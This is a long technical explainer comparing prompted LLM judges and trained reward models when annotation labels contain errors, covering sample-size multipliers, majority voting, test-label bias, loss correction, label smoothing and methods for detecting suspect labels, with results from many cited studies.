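The best prompt contained only weak labels at every budget, so it used the same kind of labels as fine-tuning only at $17 and $65. At $17 the difference was 2 points, well within the variation between runs. At $65, which buys 650 weak labels, fine-tuning led by 12 points. Its 29-point lead doesn't compare the methods on the same kind of labels, because its 87% came from high-quality labels alone.

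The flat 58% for prompting could not have fallen as the budget grew, because each figure is the best result at or below that budget. It does show that none of the longer prompts in the experiment, or those with cleaner labels, beat a cheap one. When Mallen and Belrose raised the price of weak labels to 50 cents, the best prompt scored 52% with $5 and 58% with $17, so the 58% prompt probably contained between 11 and 34 examples. At that price, $17 of fine-tuning scored 50%, no better than guessing. Prompting therefore did better than fine-tuning with a few dozen labels but worse with several hundred.

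A modern judge would probably start well above 58%. Llama-3 8B wasn't trained to follow instructions, and its examples used "0" and "1" as labels, which don't describe the task. A judge given a written description of a good support answer has much more information about the task.

Mallen and Belrose also found that the quality of examples in the prompt hardly mattered, while the quality of fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. But they tested this by fine-tuning Llama on prompts that already contained examples, so the result doesn't show that prompted judges are safe from label errors. Fine-tuning may have taught the model the task so well that the examples added nothing, or taught it to give unreliable examples little weight. A judge with fixed weights is not fine-tuned, so it has neither protection. The tasks also had known correct answers, so the results are weak evidence about judgements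 of tone or helpfulness.

### Resisting wrong labels or ignoring all of them

An evaluator that ignores its labels isn't hurt by wrong ones or helped by correct ones. Kang and colleagues saw something close to this in their test on hateful tweets. When one method of choosing examples picked mostly harmless tweets, the models' accuracy was lower but steadier as errors increased. When another method picked a more balanced set, accuracy fell clearly as errors increased.

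A method's accuracy may hold up under noisy labels because it resists the errors or because the labels have little effect on it. An experimenter needs to measure accuracy without labels, with clean labels and with noisy labels to tell these apart. The gain is the improvement from no labels to clean ones, and the loss is the drop from clean labels to noisy ones. For a reward model, accuracy without labels is 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The figures in this table are invented.

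| Evaluator | No labels | Clean labels | 20% wrong | Gain | Loss | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that ignores its examples | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Judge that learns from its examples | 75% | 82% | 79% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Reward model | 50% | 84% | 80% | 34 | 4 | 12% |

The judge that ignores its examples loses the least accuracy to label errors, but it is the least accurate of the three at a 20% error rate. The reward model loses the most points but the smallest share of what it learned. A company choosing between them should mainly compare their expected accuracy at its own error rate. The gain and loss explain that accuracy. If a judge's loss is larger than its gain, the company should delete the examples.

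*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* proposes a similar measure for prompts:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples).

A result of 0 means that the examples help just as much with random labels as with correct ones, and 1 means that they help only if their labels are correct. By this standard, the models that Min and colleagues tested were not very responsive. Even prompts in which every label was wrong did significantly better than prompts without examples.

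For preference judges, there are figures for how much correctly labelled examples help, but not for how much mislabelled ones hurt. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, added seven correctly labelled examples to the prompt of a judge with 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.1% to 83.6%. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points on difficult chat comparisons but fell by 0.8 points on ordinary chat. A written rubric raised the average by 4.9 points without any labelled examples.

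So correct examples improved this judge by about 4.5 points, though some of that gain may have come from the examples' format. Kang and colleagues tested models on other tasks and found that they lost roughly 2 to 6 points at a 20% error rate. A similar loss could cancel between nearly half and all of the judge's gain, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A reward model has more to gain from labels than a prompted judge does. In Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on the original labels was 17.4 points more accurate than one trained with half the labels swapped, which performed at chance. Swapping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, about 14% of that gain.

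Agreement with the annotators can also show how many of their errors an evaluator has copied. Suppose annotators label 80% of new pairs correctly and a reward model matches 85% of their labels. Even if it matches every correct label, it must also match a quarter of the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured agreement separately for items that the weak teacher got right and items that it got wrong. The fine-tuned models' agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy, so they had copied some mistakes, though larger models copied fewer.

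### Trained and prompted judges under changed conditions

Recent comparisons show what trained judges learn from their labels and how well it carries over to new data. None of them varies the rate of label errors, so they provide only indirect evidence about noisy labels.

The most dramatic result comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), in which judges had to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. The benchmark's creators knew the correct answers because they had inserted one error into each of 311 runs. But they had also accidentally left a clue. In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the faulty step.

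Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, and these judges found the error in 99.7–100% of runs they had not seen in training. GPT-4.1, used as a zero-shot judge, found it in 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which removed the clue but left the error in place.

| Judge | Accuracy lost when the clue moved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 4.2 points |
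| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 30.9 and 35.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 points |

The Qwen3-8B rows are especially useful because they share the same starting model. Fine-tuning made the model about seven times as sensitive to the change. The fine-tuned versions still found about 64% and 69% of the errors, more than GPT-4.1 found after the same change, so a larger drop does not always mean a worse final result.

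The fine-tuned judges had learned a pattern that predicted the labels. They were not copying annotators' mistakes, because the labels in this experiment were correct. A reward model can learn annotators' shared preference for long answers in the same way. The zero-shot judges had seen no labels to learn the pattern from. A judge with labelled examples in its prompt might have learned it too, but Xu and Gao didn't test one.

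Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy without any deliberate change to the data. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels and tested it on 590 other items, where its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. The drop came from safety comparisons, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Accuracy on the remaining items rose by 2.5 points.

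Mukherjee and Sitaram got better results when they used the same labels to train a probe, a very small classifier that takes the judge's internal activations as input and leaves its weights unchanged. The probe reached 75.3%. It may have done better because it had only 41 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise many individual labels, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers also hadn't tuned their fine-tuning settings. In another of their comparisons, a lighter form of fine-tuning reached 72.4% and the probe 63.4%, so the ranking depends heavily on how the judge is trained.

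Trained judges can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to recognise correct solutions to maths problems written by older models, then tested them on solutions from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer solutions raised accuracy in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The study had no prompted judge for comparison, so it can't rule out that some of the decline occurred because newer models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot.

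Training a reward model can still be worthwhile. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which evaluates AI-built websites by clicking through them, uses both an off-the-shelf judge and a trained reward model. It notes that the reward model can be more accurate and cheaper to run if there is enough training data from the same domain. Training is risky when the labels are plentiful but share a misleading pattern, or when the answers have changed since the company collected them.

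### How errors in the test labels change the result

Suppose an evaluator's true accuracy is a, and a share η of the test labels is wrong at random. The evaluator matches a test label if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a.

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 80%, one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68%.

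| Wrong test labels | Score of a 90% evaluator | Score of an 80% evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 20% | 74% | 68% | 6 points |
| 30% | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

The better evaluator stays ahead on average, but the difference is harder to detect. If both evaluators judge the same pairs, a company with 20% errors in its test labels needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to be as sure of the result as it would be with error-free labels. If it knows the error rate η, it can recover the true accuracy by subtracting η from the score and dividing by 1 − 2η.

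Wrong test labels also make degradation look milder, which matters when comparing results from different studies. As noted earlier, errors in HH-RLHF's test labels may make a reward model's loss look about half its true size. If so, the 2.5 points that Wu's model lost at a 20% swap rate would be about 4.9, within the 2-to-6-point range that Kang and colleagues found for prompted models. Without this correction, the reward model would seem more robust than most of the prompted models. Comparing evaluators by the share of the gain they lose avoids this problem, because random test errors shrink the gain and the loss by the same factor.

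The correction fails when the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. The annotators in the earlier example mislabel 3% of pairs in which the longer answer is better and 60% of the others. The reward model trained on their labels always scores the longer answer higher, which is the better one in 70% of pairs. Suppose a prompted judge is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is longer.

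| Evaluator | True accuracy | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that always prefers the longer answer | 70% | 86% |
| Prompted judge | 90% | 74% |
| Perfect evaluator | 100% | 80% |

The company would choose the reward model, which scores higher on this test than a perfect evaluator would. More test pairs from the same annotators would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

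An unusually high score can be a warning sign. On MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot comparisons, the best probes that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained matched 75.6% of the human labels on average, although people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time. If people's errors were independent, that agreement rate would mean that they mislabel 23% of comparisons, and the probes would need a true accuracy of about 97% to match as many labels as they did. That is hard to believe of small classifiers. The probes may have learned some of the annotators' habits, or the test labels may be more reliable than the agreement rate suggests.

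A prompted judge can also benefit from biased test labels if it happens to share the bias. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the superficially better answer is the worse one, 50 open models matched the correct verdict only 45.6% of the time, less often than guessing would. Those models would have scored much higher against labels from annotators misled by the same surface features.

As a simple check, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a classifier on answer length alone and measuring how many of the test labels it predicts. It predicted 52% on JudgeBench, which is close to chance. On RewardBench 2 it predicted 96%, more than their best probes, so an evaluator could do very well on that test without reading the answers.

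## How many labels does each need at a given error rate?

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a reward model needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels as it would if all were correct. A prompted judge has room for only a few examples, so checking their labels helps it more than labeling thousands of new pairs. If annotators share a bias, more labels of the same kind won't correct it in either evaluator.

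### Why random errors multiply the labels needed

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who spends a while searching every traveller to learn how to recognise smugglers. The official sometimes misses a hidden stash, so some examples have the wrong label. Angluin and Laird assume that each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and that the learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

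By the same calculation as for wrong test labels, a rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of

η + d(1 − 2η).

A perfect rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. When the labels are clean, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 10 percentage points more of them than the perfect rule does. When 20% of the labels are wrong, the gap shrinks to 6 points.

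The learner has to detect that gap despite chance variation, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the gap is 0.6 times as large, the learner needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. At an error rate of η, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Error rate | A 10-point gap shrinks to | Labels needed for each clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 |
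| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 |

The multiplier rises steeply, so a company that plans for an error rate of 20% when the true rate is 30% will collect less than half the labels it needs. Angluin and Laird prove that the learner can estimate η from the labels themselves, because the best rule's rate of disagreement with them approaches η as labels accumulate. A reward model's rate of disagreement with held-out labels gives a rough upper limit on the rate of symmetric errors.

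*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extends the result to errors that are more common in one direction. Its bound on the learner's error contains the factor 1/(1 − μ − ν), where μ and ν are again the error rates on good and bad answers. When both rates equal η, the factor is 1/(1 − 2η). Bounds of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed grows with the square of the factor. To use the result, the developer has to know the two error rates, at least approximately, and adjust the training loss for them.

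For preference pairs, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) find the same factor in *Provably Robust DPO*. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and note that their method also applies to reward models. With n pairs and d adjustable parameters, their error bound is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2η), again for a loss adjusted to a known error rate. A bound in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) differs only slightly, requiring n / log n rather than n to grow as 1/(1 − 2η)².

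These are all guarantees about how many labels are enough, so the multiplier is a planning estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is accurate for close pairs and too low for clear ones. Suppose we want to find out which of two answers people prefer, and 20% of the labels are flipped. If careful annotators would split almost evenly, the flips multiply the labels needed by 2.8. If 73% of them would choose the better answer, the multiplier is 3.3, and if 90% would, it is 5.9. The 90% pair still needs less than a third as many labels as the 73% pair, because clear pairs need so few labels without flips. This fits the proof by Luo and colleagues that clear preferences are easier to learn from.

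### Why more labels don't correct one-sided errors

The multiplier assumes that correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of item. Angluin and Laird give an example where this assumption fails, with two kinds of item that both belong in the target category. The first kind makes up 10% of items and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the second makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. The correct rule, which accepts both kinds, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that accepts only the second kind disagrees with 47.2%, so it looks better, and more labels make the learner more likely to choose it.

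One-sided errors can also shift an evaluator's standard. Suppose annotators never reject a good support answer but accept 40% of bad ones. If an answer has a probability g of being good, annotators accept it with probability g + 0.4(1 − g), which exceeds one half whenever g is above 17%. An ordinary classifier trained on unlimited labels of this kind would accept answers that are probably bad. The company can correct the threshold only if it knows the 40% figure, in which case the formula of Natarajan and colleagues gives the familiar multiplier of 2.8.

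Repeated votes don't help with a shared bias either. If three of the length-biased annotators described earlier vote on each pair, the error rate falls from 3% to 0.3% when the longer answer is better but rises from 60% to 65% when the shorter answer is better. The average error rate falls only from 20.1% to 19.6%, and the labels become more biased against short answers.

### Three votes per pair, or three pairs?

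Suppose the support company can pay for 12,000 judgments, and annotators get 20% wrong at random. It could collect one vote on each of 12,000 pairs or three votes on each of 4,000. A majority of three is wrong if at least two of the votes are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

At that error rate, a reward model needs about 1.6 majority labels to match one clean label. Each majority label takes three votes, so the company needs 4.8 votes per clean label, compared with 2.8 if it collects single votes on new pairs. Its 12,000 judgments are equivalent to about 4,300 clean labels if each pair gets one vote and 2,500 if each gets three.

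By this formula, single votes are a better choice than majorities of three for a reward model at any error rate below one half. At a 10% error rate, matching one clean label takes 1.6 single votes, or 3.4 votes if they are grouped into majorities of three. At 30%, it takes 6.3 single votes or 9.3 grouped votes.

The calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing to collect. That is nearly true if a chatbot can produce two more answers in seconds, but less so if each answer is a long research report or customers rarely ask the relevant question. At a 20% error rate, repeated votes are cheaper when a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a judgment.

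The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard, which overstates how much repeated votes help. With the earlier mixture of easy and hard pairs, which annotators mislabel 5% and 35% of the time respectively, three votes reduce the average error rate only from 20% to about 14%.

An experiment with a fixed number of annotations supports labelling each item once. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, trained three language models on four tasks, using 12,000 annotations for each. Labelling 12,000 items once always gave better results than labelling 4,000 items three times. For detecting offensive posts, average accuracy was 81.5% with single labels and 80.4% with majority votes. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 58.7% with single labels and 56.9% with majority votes.

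Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise, labelling 10,000 items once and then using the remaining 2,000 annotations to get two more votes on each of the 1,000 labels that looked most suspicious. Their best method of choosing those labels gave average accuracies of 81.6% and 59.1% on the two tasks, slightly higher than with single labels alone.

Other studies find that repeated votes can be worthwhile when annotators are unreliable. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly when annotators' accuracy exceeds a threshold. It also cites earlier work in which repeated labels helped below a threshold. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated annotators with different error rates on a robot-navigation dataset and found that relabelling became vital when the error rate exceeded 20%,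 even with plenty of unlabelled items.

The simple formula has no such threshold. This may be partly because a model trained on limited data can memorise wrong labels, which the formula leaves out, and partly because *ActiveLab* selected which items to relabel, whereas the calculation above gives every pair three votes. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also proposes sending suspect labels back for rechecking, to the same annotator if necessary. That would catch many misclicks, but an annotator who prefers long answers will probably give the same wrong label again.

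### Why a judge gains more from repeated votes

There is little reason to expect the formula to work for a judge, where it would suggest replacing four clean examples with eleven noisy ones. Angluin and Laird's learner starts with no preference among its rules and chooses the one that fits the labels best. A judge's weights are fixed, it already has a standard of quality, and it may copy the example that most resembles the new item, so adding noisy examples can give it more errors to copy. In the experiments by Mallen and Belrose described earlier, larger budgets didn't raise the best prompt's accuracy above 58%.

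A company with room for four labeled examples in its prompt can instead collect extra votes to get those four labels right. The table assumes that each annotator errs independently 20% of the time.

| Votes on each example | Total votes | Chance that all four labels are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 41% |
| 3 | 12 | 64% |
| 5 | 20 | 79% |
| 11 | 44 | 95% |

Collecting three votes instead of one on each of the four examples takes only eight more judgments and reduces the chance of two or more wrong labels from 18% to 6%. Eight judgments would make no noticeable difference to a reward model trained on 12,000 pairs. Each label in the prompt affects every verdict, so the company might do even better by having a few colleagues discuss the four examples. Discussion seems to have resolved most disagreements among the summarisation researchers.

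These figures describe the labels, not the judge's accuracy. A judge with a strong standard may ignore one wrong example, so the extra votes may prevent a loss of only a few points. But they take little work to collect, and they reduce the chance that the prompt happens to include wrong labels.

### A measured learning curve

Khan and Misri measured both the number of labels and their error rate in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026). They trained Laya, the classifier mentioned earlier that picks one of several options for a message. Laya has about 395 million parameters, and a language model wrote its 2,818 training rows and its test items.

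Before this training, Laya's accuracy was 69.4%. It rose to 74.3% with 143 rows, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 87.0% with 2,108. It barely changed after that, reaching 86.9% with all 2,818 rows.

The researchers then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. In most runs, they chose the wrong option at random. In one, they always used the option that the clean models were most likely to confuse with the right answer. They fitted a curve to the clean results to estimate how many clean rows would have given the same accuracy.

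| Wrong labels | Rows | Accuracy | Change from clean labels | Equivalent clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random option | 2,818 | 86.7% | −0.2 points | – |
| 20%, random option | 2,818 | 83.5% | −3.4 points | 1,098 |
| 20%, random option | 1,413 | 79.7% | −5.6 points | 481 |
| 40%, random option | 2,818 | 78.1% | −8.7 points | – |
| 20%, most confusable option | 2,818 | 79.4% | −7.4 points | 455 |

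At a 10% error rate, the loss was too small to detect, although the 95% interval includes losses of up to 1.7 points. The formula predicts that 2,818 rows with 10% errors are equivalent to about 1,800 clean ones, which would mean a loss of roughly 0.8 points on the clean curve. The experiment therefore can't show that 10% noise is harmless.

At a 20% error rate, it took 2.6 noisy rows to match one clean row with the full dataset and 2.9 with half of it, close to the formula's 2.8. The match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes two possible labels. Most of these questions had at least three options, and errors spread over several options should do less harm. At 40%, the formula's multiplier of 25 is clearly too high for this classifier. Its accuracy matched what roughly 350–450 clean rows would give, a multiplier of six to eight.

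Errors that always went to the most confusable option increased the number of labels needed much more, to 6.2 noisy rows for each clean one. These errors reinforce each other, as do errors caused by annotators' shared preference for long answers.

Laya is a small decision classifier, not a reward model, and no human wrote its labels. Its test items came from the same source as its training rows, so accuracy on real messages could be lower. Khan and Misri trained only one model for each noisy condition, and they consider the estimate of the equivalent number of clean rows reliable only to an order of magnitude.

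### How many labels developers use in practice

Judges can be tuned on very small datasets. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tuned a judge that scores answers from ChatInvent, an AI research assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts rated 30 answers on four qualities, including completeness and relevance. The researchers tuned the judge on the majority verdicts for 20 answers and tested it on the other ten. The finished prompt contained eight labelled examples.

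Agreement with the experts, counting a near miss as half a match, rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on the ten test answers. Each answer was scored on four qualities, which gives only 40 scores, so the improvement amounts to moving five of them one step closer to the experts' scores. The 20 tuning answers required 400 expert ratings, because five people rated each answer on all four qualities. Counting only the items in a dataset can therefore leave out most of the annotation work.

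Specialised reward models can also do well with relatively few pairs. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers to questions about supplied documents. A language model had checked whether each answer was relevant and supported by the documents. They compared their models with general reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests how well models judge such answers. Guessing would score 50%.

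| Training pairs | Reward models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, specialised | RAGferee (7–24 billion parameters) | 70.0–75.2% |
| 80,000, general | Skywork (8 and 27 billion) | 59.4–59.7% |
| 2.4 million, general | InternLM-2 (7 and 20 billion) | 50.1–57.0% |

The models had different starting points, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. But when Coman and colleagues trained their own models on the 4,000 pairs without the documents, accuracy fell to 52.3–56.9%. What a model learns from the pairs can therefore matter more than how many pairs there are. For judging support answers, a million general preferences may not replace a few thousand relevant ones.

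Large datasets remain common. The same comparison includes an evaluator trained on 680,000 pairs, and the 2026 experiment by Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 comparisons (300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts). A reward model supplied those 300,000 labels, which would have been expensive to collect from people. Their results suggest that the benefit of optimising against a reward model grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

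### Estimates at realistic error rates

The number of labels needed varies between reward models, so the estimates below start from 4,000 clean pairs, the size of the RAGferee dataset. A company that would need 80,000 clean pairs can multiply the reward-model figures by 20.

Both evaluators also need labels for testing. About 250 clean test pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, the same precision takes about 930 pairs, after correcting the score for those errors. A judge can therefore need many more labels for testing than for the examples in its prompt.

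The judge estimates use enough votes to give at least a 95% chance that all four examples are labeled correctly. At a 30% error rate, each example needs 29 votes, so discussing the example or using a more reliable annotator would be more practical. All the calculated figures assume that errors are random and independent, and the reward-model figures also assume that new pairs are free.

For comparison, the table also includes the losses Wu measured on HH-RLHF without adding any pairs. These figures probably understate the loss of clean accuracy.

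| What the company wants | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model equal to one trained on 4,000 clean pairs, one vote per pair | 6,250 votes (calculated) | 11,100 votes (calculated) | 25,000 votes (calculated) |
| The same reward model, three votes per pair | 13,500 votes (calculated) | 19,100 votes (calculated) | 37,200 votes (calculated) |
| Reward model with no extra labels | 0.9 points lost (measured) | 2.5 points lost (measured) | 4.5 points lost (measured) |
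| Laya classifier equal to one trained on about 1,100 clean rows | no estimate | 2,818 rows (measured, using a fitted curve) | no estimate |
| Judge with four examples, probably all correct | 20 votes (calculated) | 44 votes (calculated) | 116 votes (calculated) |
| Test set for either evaluator, accurate to within 5 points | 460 votes (calculated) | 930 votes (calculated) | 2,260 votes (calculated) |

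## What reduces the damage in each?

Developers can protect a reward model from random label errors by correcting its loss, limiting its confidence or leaving out suspect labels, but the measured gains are often small. A prompted judge has so few examples that checking each one is usually simpler than any statistical correction. Shared biases are much harder to repair in either evaluator, and several of the methods below can make them worse.

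### Correcting the loss

Random flips shrink a reward model's margins by a predictable amount, so a developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the usual loss on a pair, and L(rejected, chosen) the loss with the label reversed. For an assumed error rate ε, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan and colleagues developed this kind of correction for classifiers, and Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to preference pairs.

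To see why it works, suppose that A is the better answer. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and A counts as "chosen". With probability ε the label is wrong and B does. Averaging over the two cases gives these weights:

- on L(A, B): ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε) = 1
- on L(B, A): (ε(1 − ε) − (1 − ε)ε) / (1 − 2ε) = 0

The average is therefore L(A, B), the loss that a correct label would give. For the refund pair, with a margin of 1 and an error rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. Because the label is right 80% of the time, the average is 0.31, which equals L(A, B).

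With enough labels, this correction would also restore the right order in the earlier example, where flips pushed answers with a link below those without one. It can't recover the information the flips destroyed, so at a 20% error rate the company still needs about 2.8 times as many labels.

The correction depends on the developer's estimate of ε. For the earlier pair, careful annotators would choose A 90% of the time, but only 74% of the labels favour A because 20% are flipped. The corrected loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of (0.74 − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

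| Assumed error rate (true rate 20%) | Best predicted probability for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | above 100% | grows without limit |

Underestimating the error rate ε leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while overestimating it inflates the margin. If the estimate is above 26%, no finite margin minimises the loss on this pair. Annotator agreement rarely gives a precise enough estimate to rule this out, since 73% agreement can mean an error rate of 16% or 26%. A developer who is unsure should choose the lower figure.

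Even with the right ε, the correction can encourage memorisation. On a single recorded label, the corrected loss equals the usual loss minus ε / (1 − 2ε) times the margin, which is a third of the margin at a 20% error rate. A model that can tell individual pairs apart can therefore keep lowering its training loss by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. Christiano and colleagues instead built the error rate into the predicted probability, which stops the loss from falling without limit. Pan and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called F-correction, with 20% of training labels flipped. On the HelpSteer dataset, it lowered the average squared error of the predicted scores only from 0.083 to 0.080.

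Correcting with a single ε also makes a shared bias worse. The length-biased annotators described earlier label only 40% of pairs correctly when the shorter answer is better. Assuming a 20% error rate lowers the better answer's probability from 40% to 33%, so the model becomes more confident in the longer, worse answer.

### Label smoothing and simpler reward models

Label smoothing adds a little of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

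(1 − α) L(chosen, rejected) + α L(rejected, chosen).

If α is 10%, the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of 2.20. Smoothing therefore limits the damage when a model memorises a wrong label, because the margin stops at 2.20 in the wrong direction. It doesn't undo the effect of flips, and for the pair in the table above, it would shrink the margin further, from 1.05 to 0.81.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that label smoothing significantly improved performance on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the clearest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss fell quickly to zero as the model learned surface patterns, but smoothing kept the loss above zero.

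Results on a wider range of data are less encouraging. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They used two starting models and two training set sizes, and added no errors to the data. Smoothing changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 points on held-out pairs and by between −3.4 and +2.4 points on RewardBench.

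Duan and colleagues' own method restricts what the reward can depend on. It computes each score from non-negative features, and training pushes most of them towards zero. With 40% of labels wrong, it improved on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7%. It also reduced the dependence on length, which few methods for noisy labels address. On hard pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by less, from 57.3% to 60.4%.

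### Finding suspect labels

A developer can also look for wrong labels and remove or reverse them. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' score margins between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on those labels.

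To check the method, they sorted held-out pairs by average margin and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% among pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest margins. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest margins did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved the models. Labels on pairs with margins near zero are harder to repair, because at 54.4% agreement, keeping them all or reversing them all isn't much better than chance.

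A vote among models trained on the same labels can't detect a bias they all share. Training on the length-biased annotators' labels produces a reward model that always prefers the longer answer, so ten such models would flag every label that favours a shorter one. These make up 14% of all labels, and 85% of them are correct. Reversing them would raise the label error rate from 20% to 30%.

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers. It works on answers rated one at a time, in these steps:

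1. A language model with fixed weights turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer in the batch.
3. The software calculates the cost of matching each recorded label with each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
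4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only a fixed share of the batch. Pan and colleagues set this share to one minus the noise that Cleanlab estimates.
5. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the rest get no weight.

Suppose annotators rate nineteen similar sets of refund steps as good and a twentieth as bad. The "bad" label is hard to match closely, because the predictions for similar answers are high and the low predictions are for very different ones. A complete matching must still include this label, but a partial matching can leave it out.

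Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with 16 other methods, including ordinary training. The table shows the average squared error on unaltered test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

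With SelectiveRM, predictions explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels, up from 9%, but the best older method did almost as well.

The experiment was also easier than training a reward model from scratch. Pan and colleagues trained only a small three-layer network on embeddings from existing models, and in the main comparison the existing model was a finished reward model. The flipped labels could not affect those embeddings, which already contained a good deal of information about quality. Pan and colleagues also injected the errors themselves, and they acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. If annotators wrongly rated most short refund answers as bad, the few correct labels would look inconsistent and the method would leave them out.

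Cho, Kim and Kim (*Learning Where It Matters*, 2026) tested errors of this kind while training chat models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They flipped labels either at random or by answer length, the latter creating a false preference for short answers. Their method, GAPO, makes smaller updates for pairs whose margins shrink most when it slightly changes the model's weights. Dr. DPO is an earlier method designed for noisy labels. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer.

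| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO helped with random errors but did worse than ordinary training when the errors depended on length. GAPO did better at a 20% error rate, but at 40% it did no better than ordinary training.

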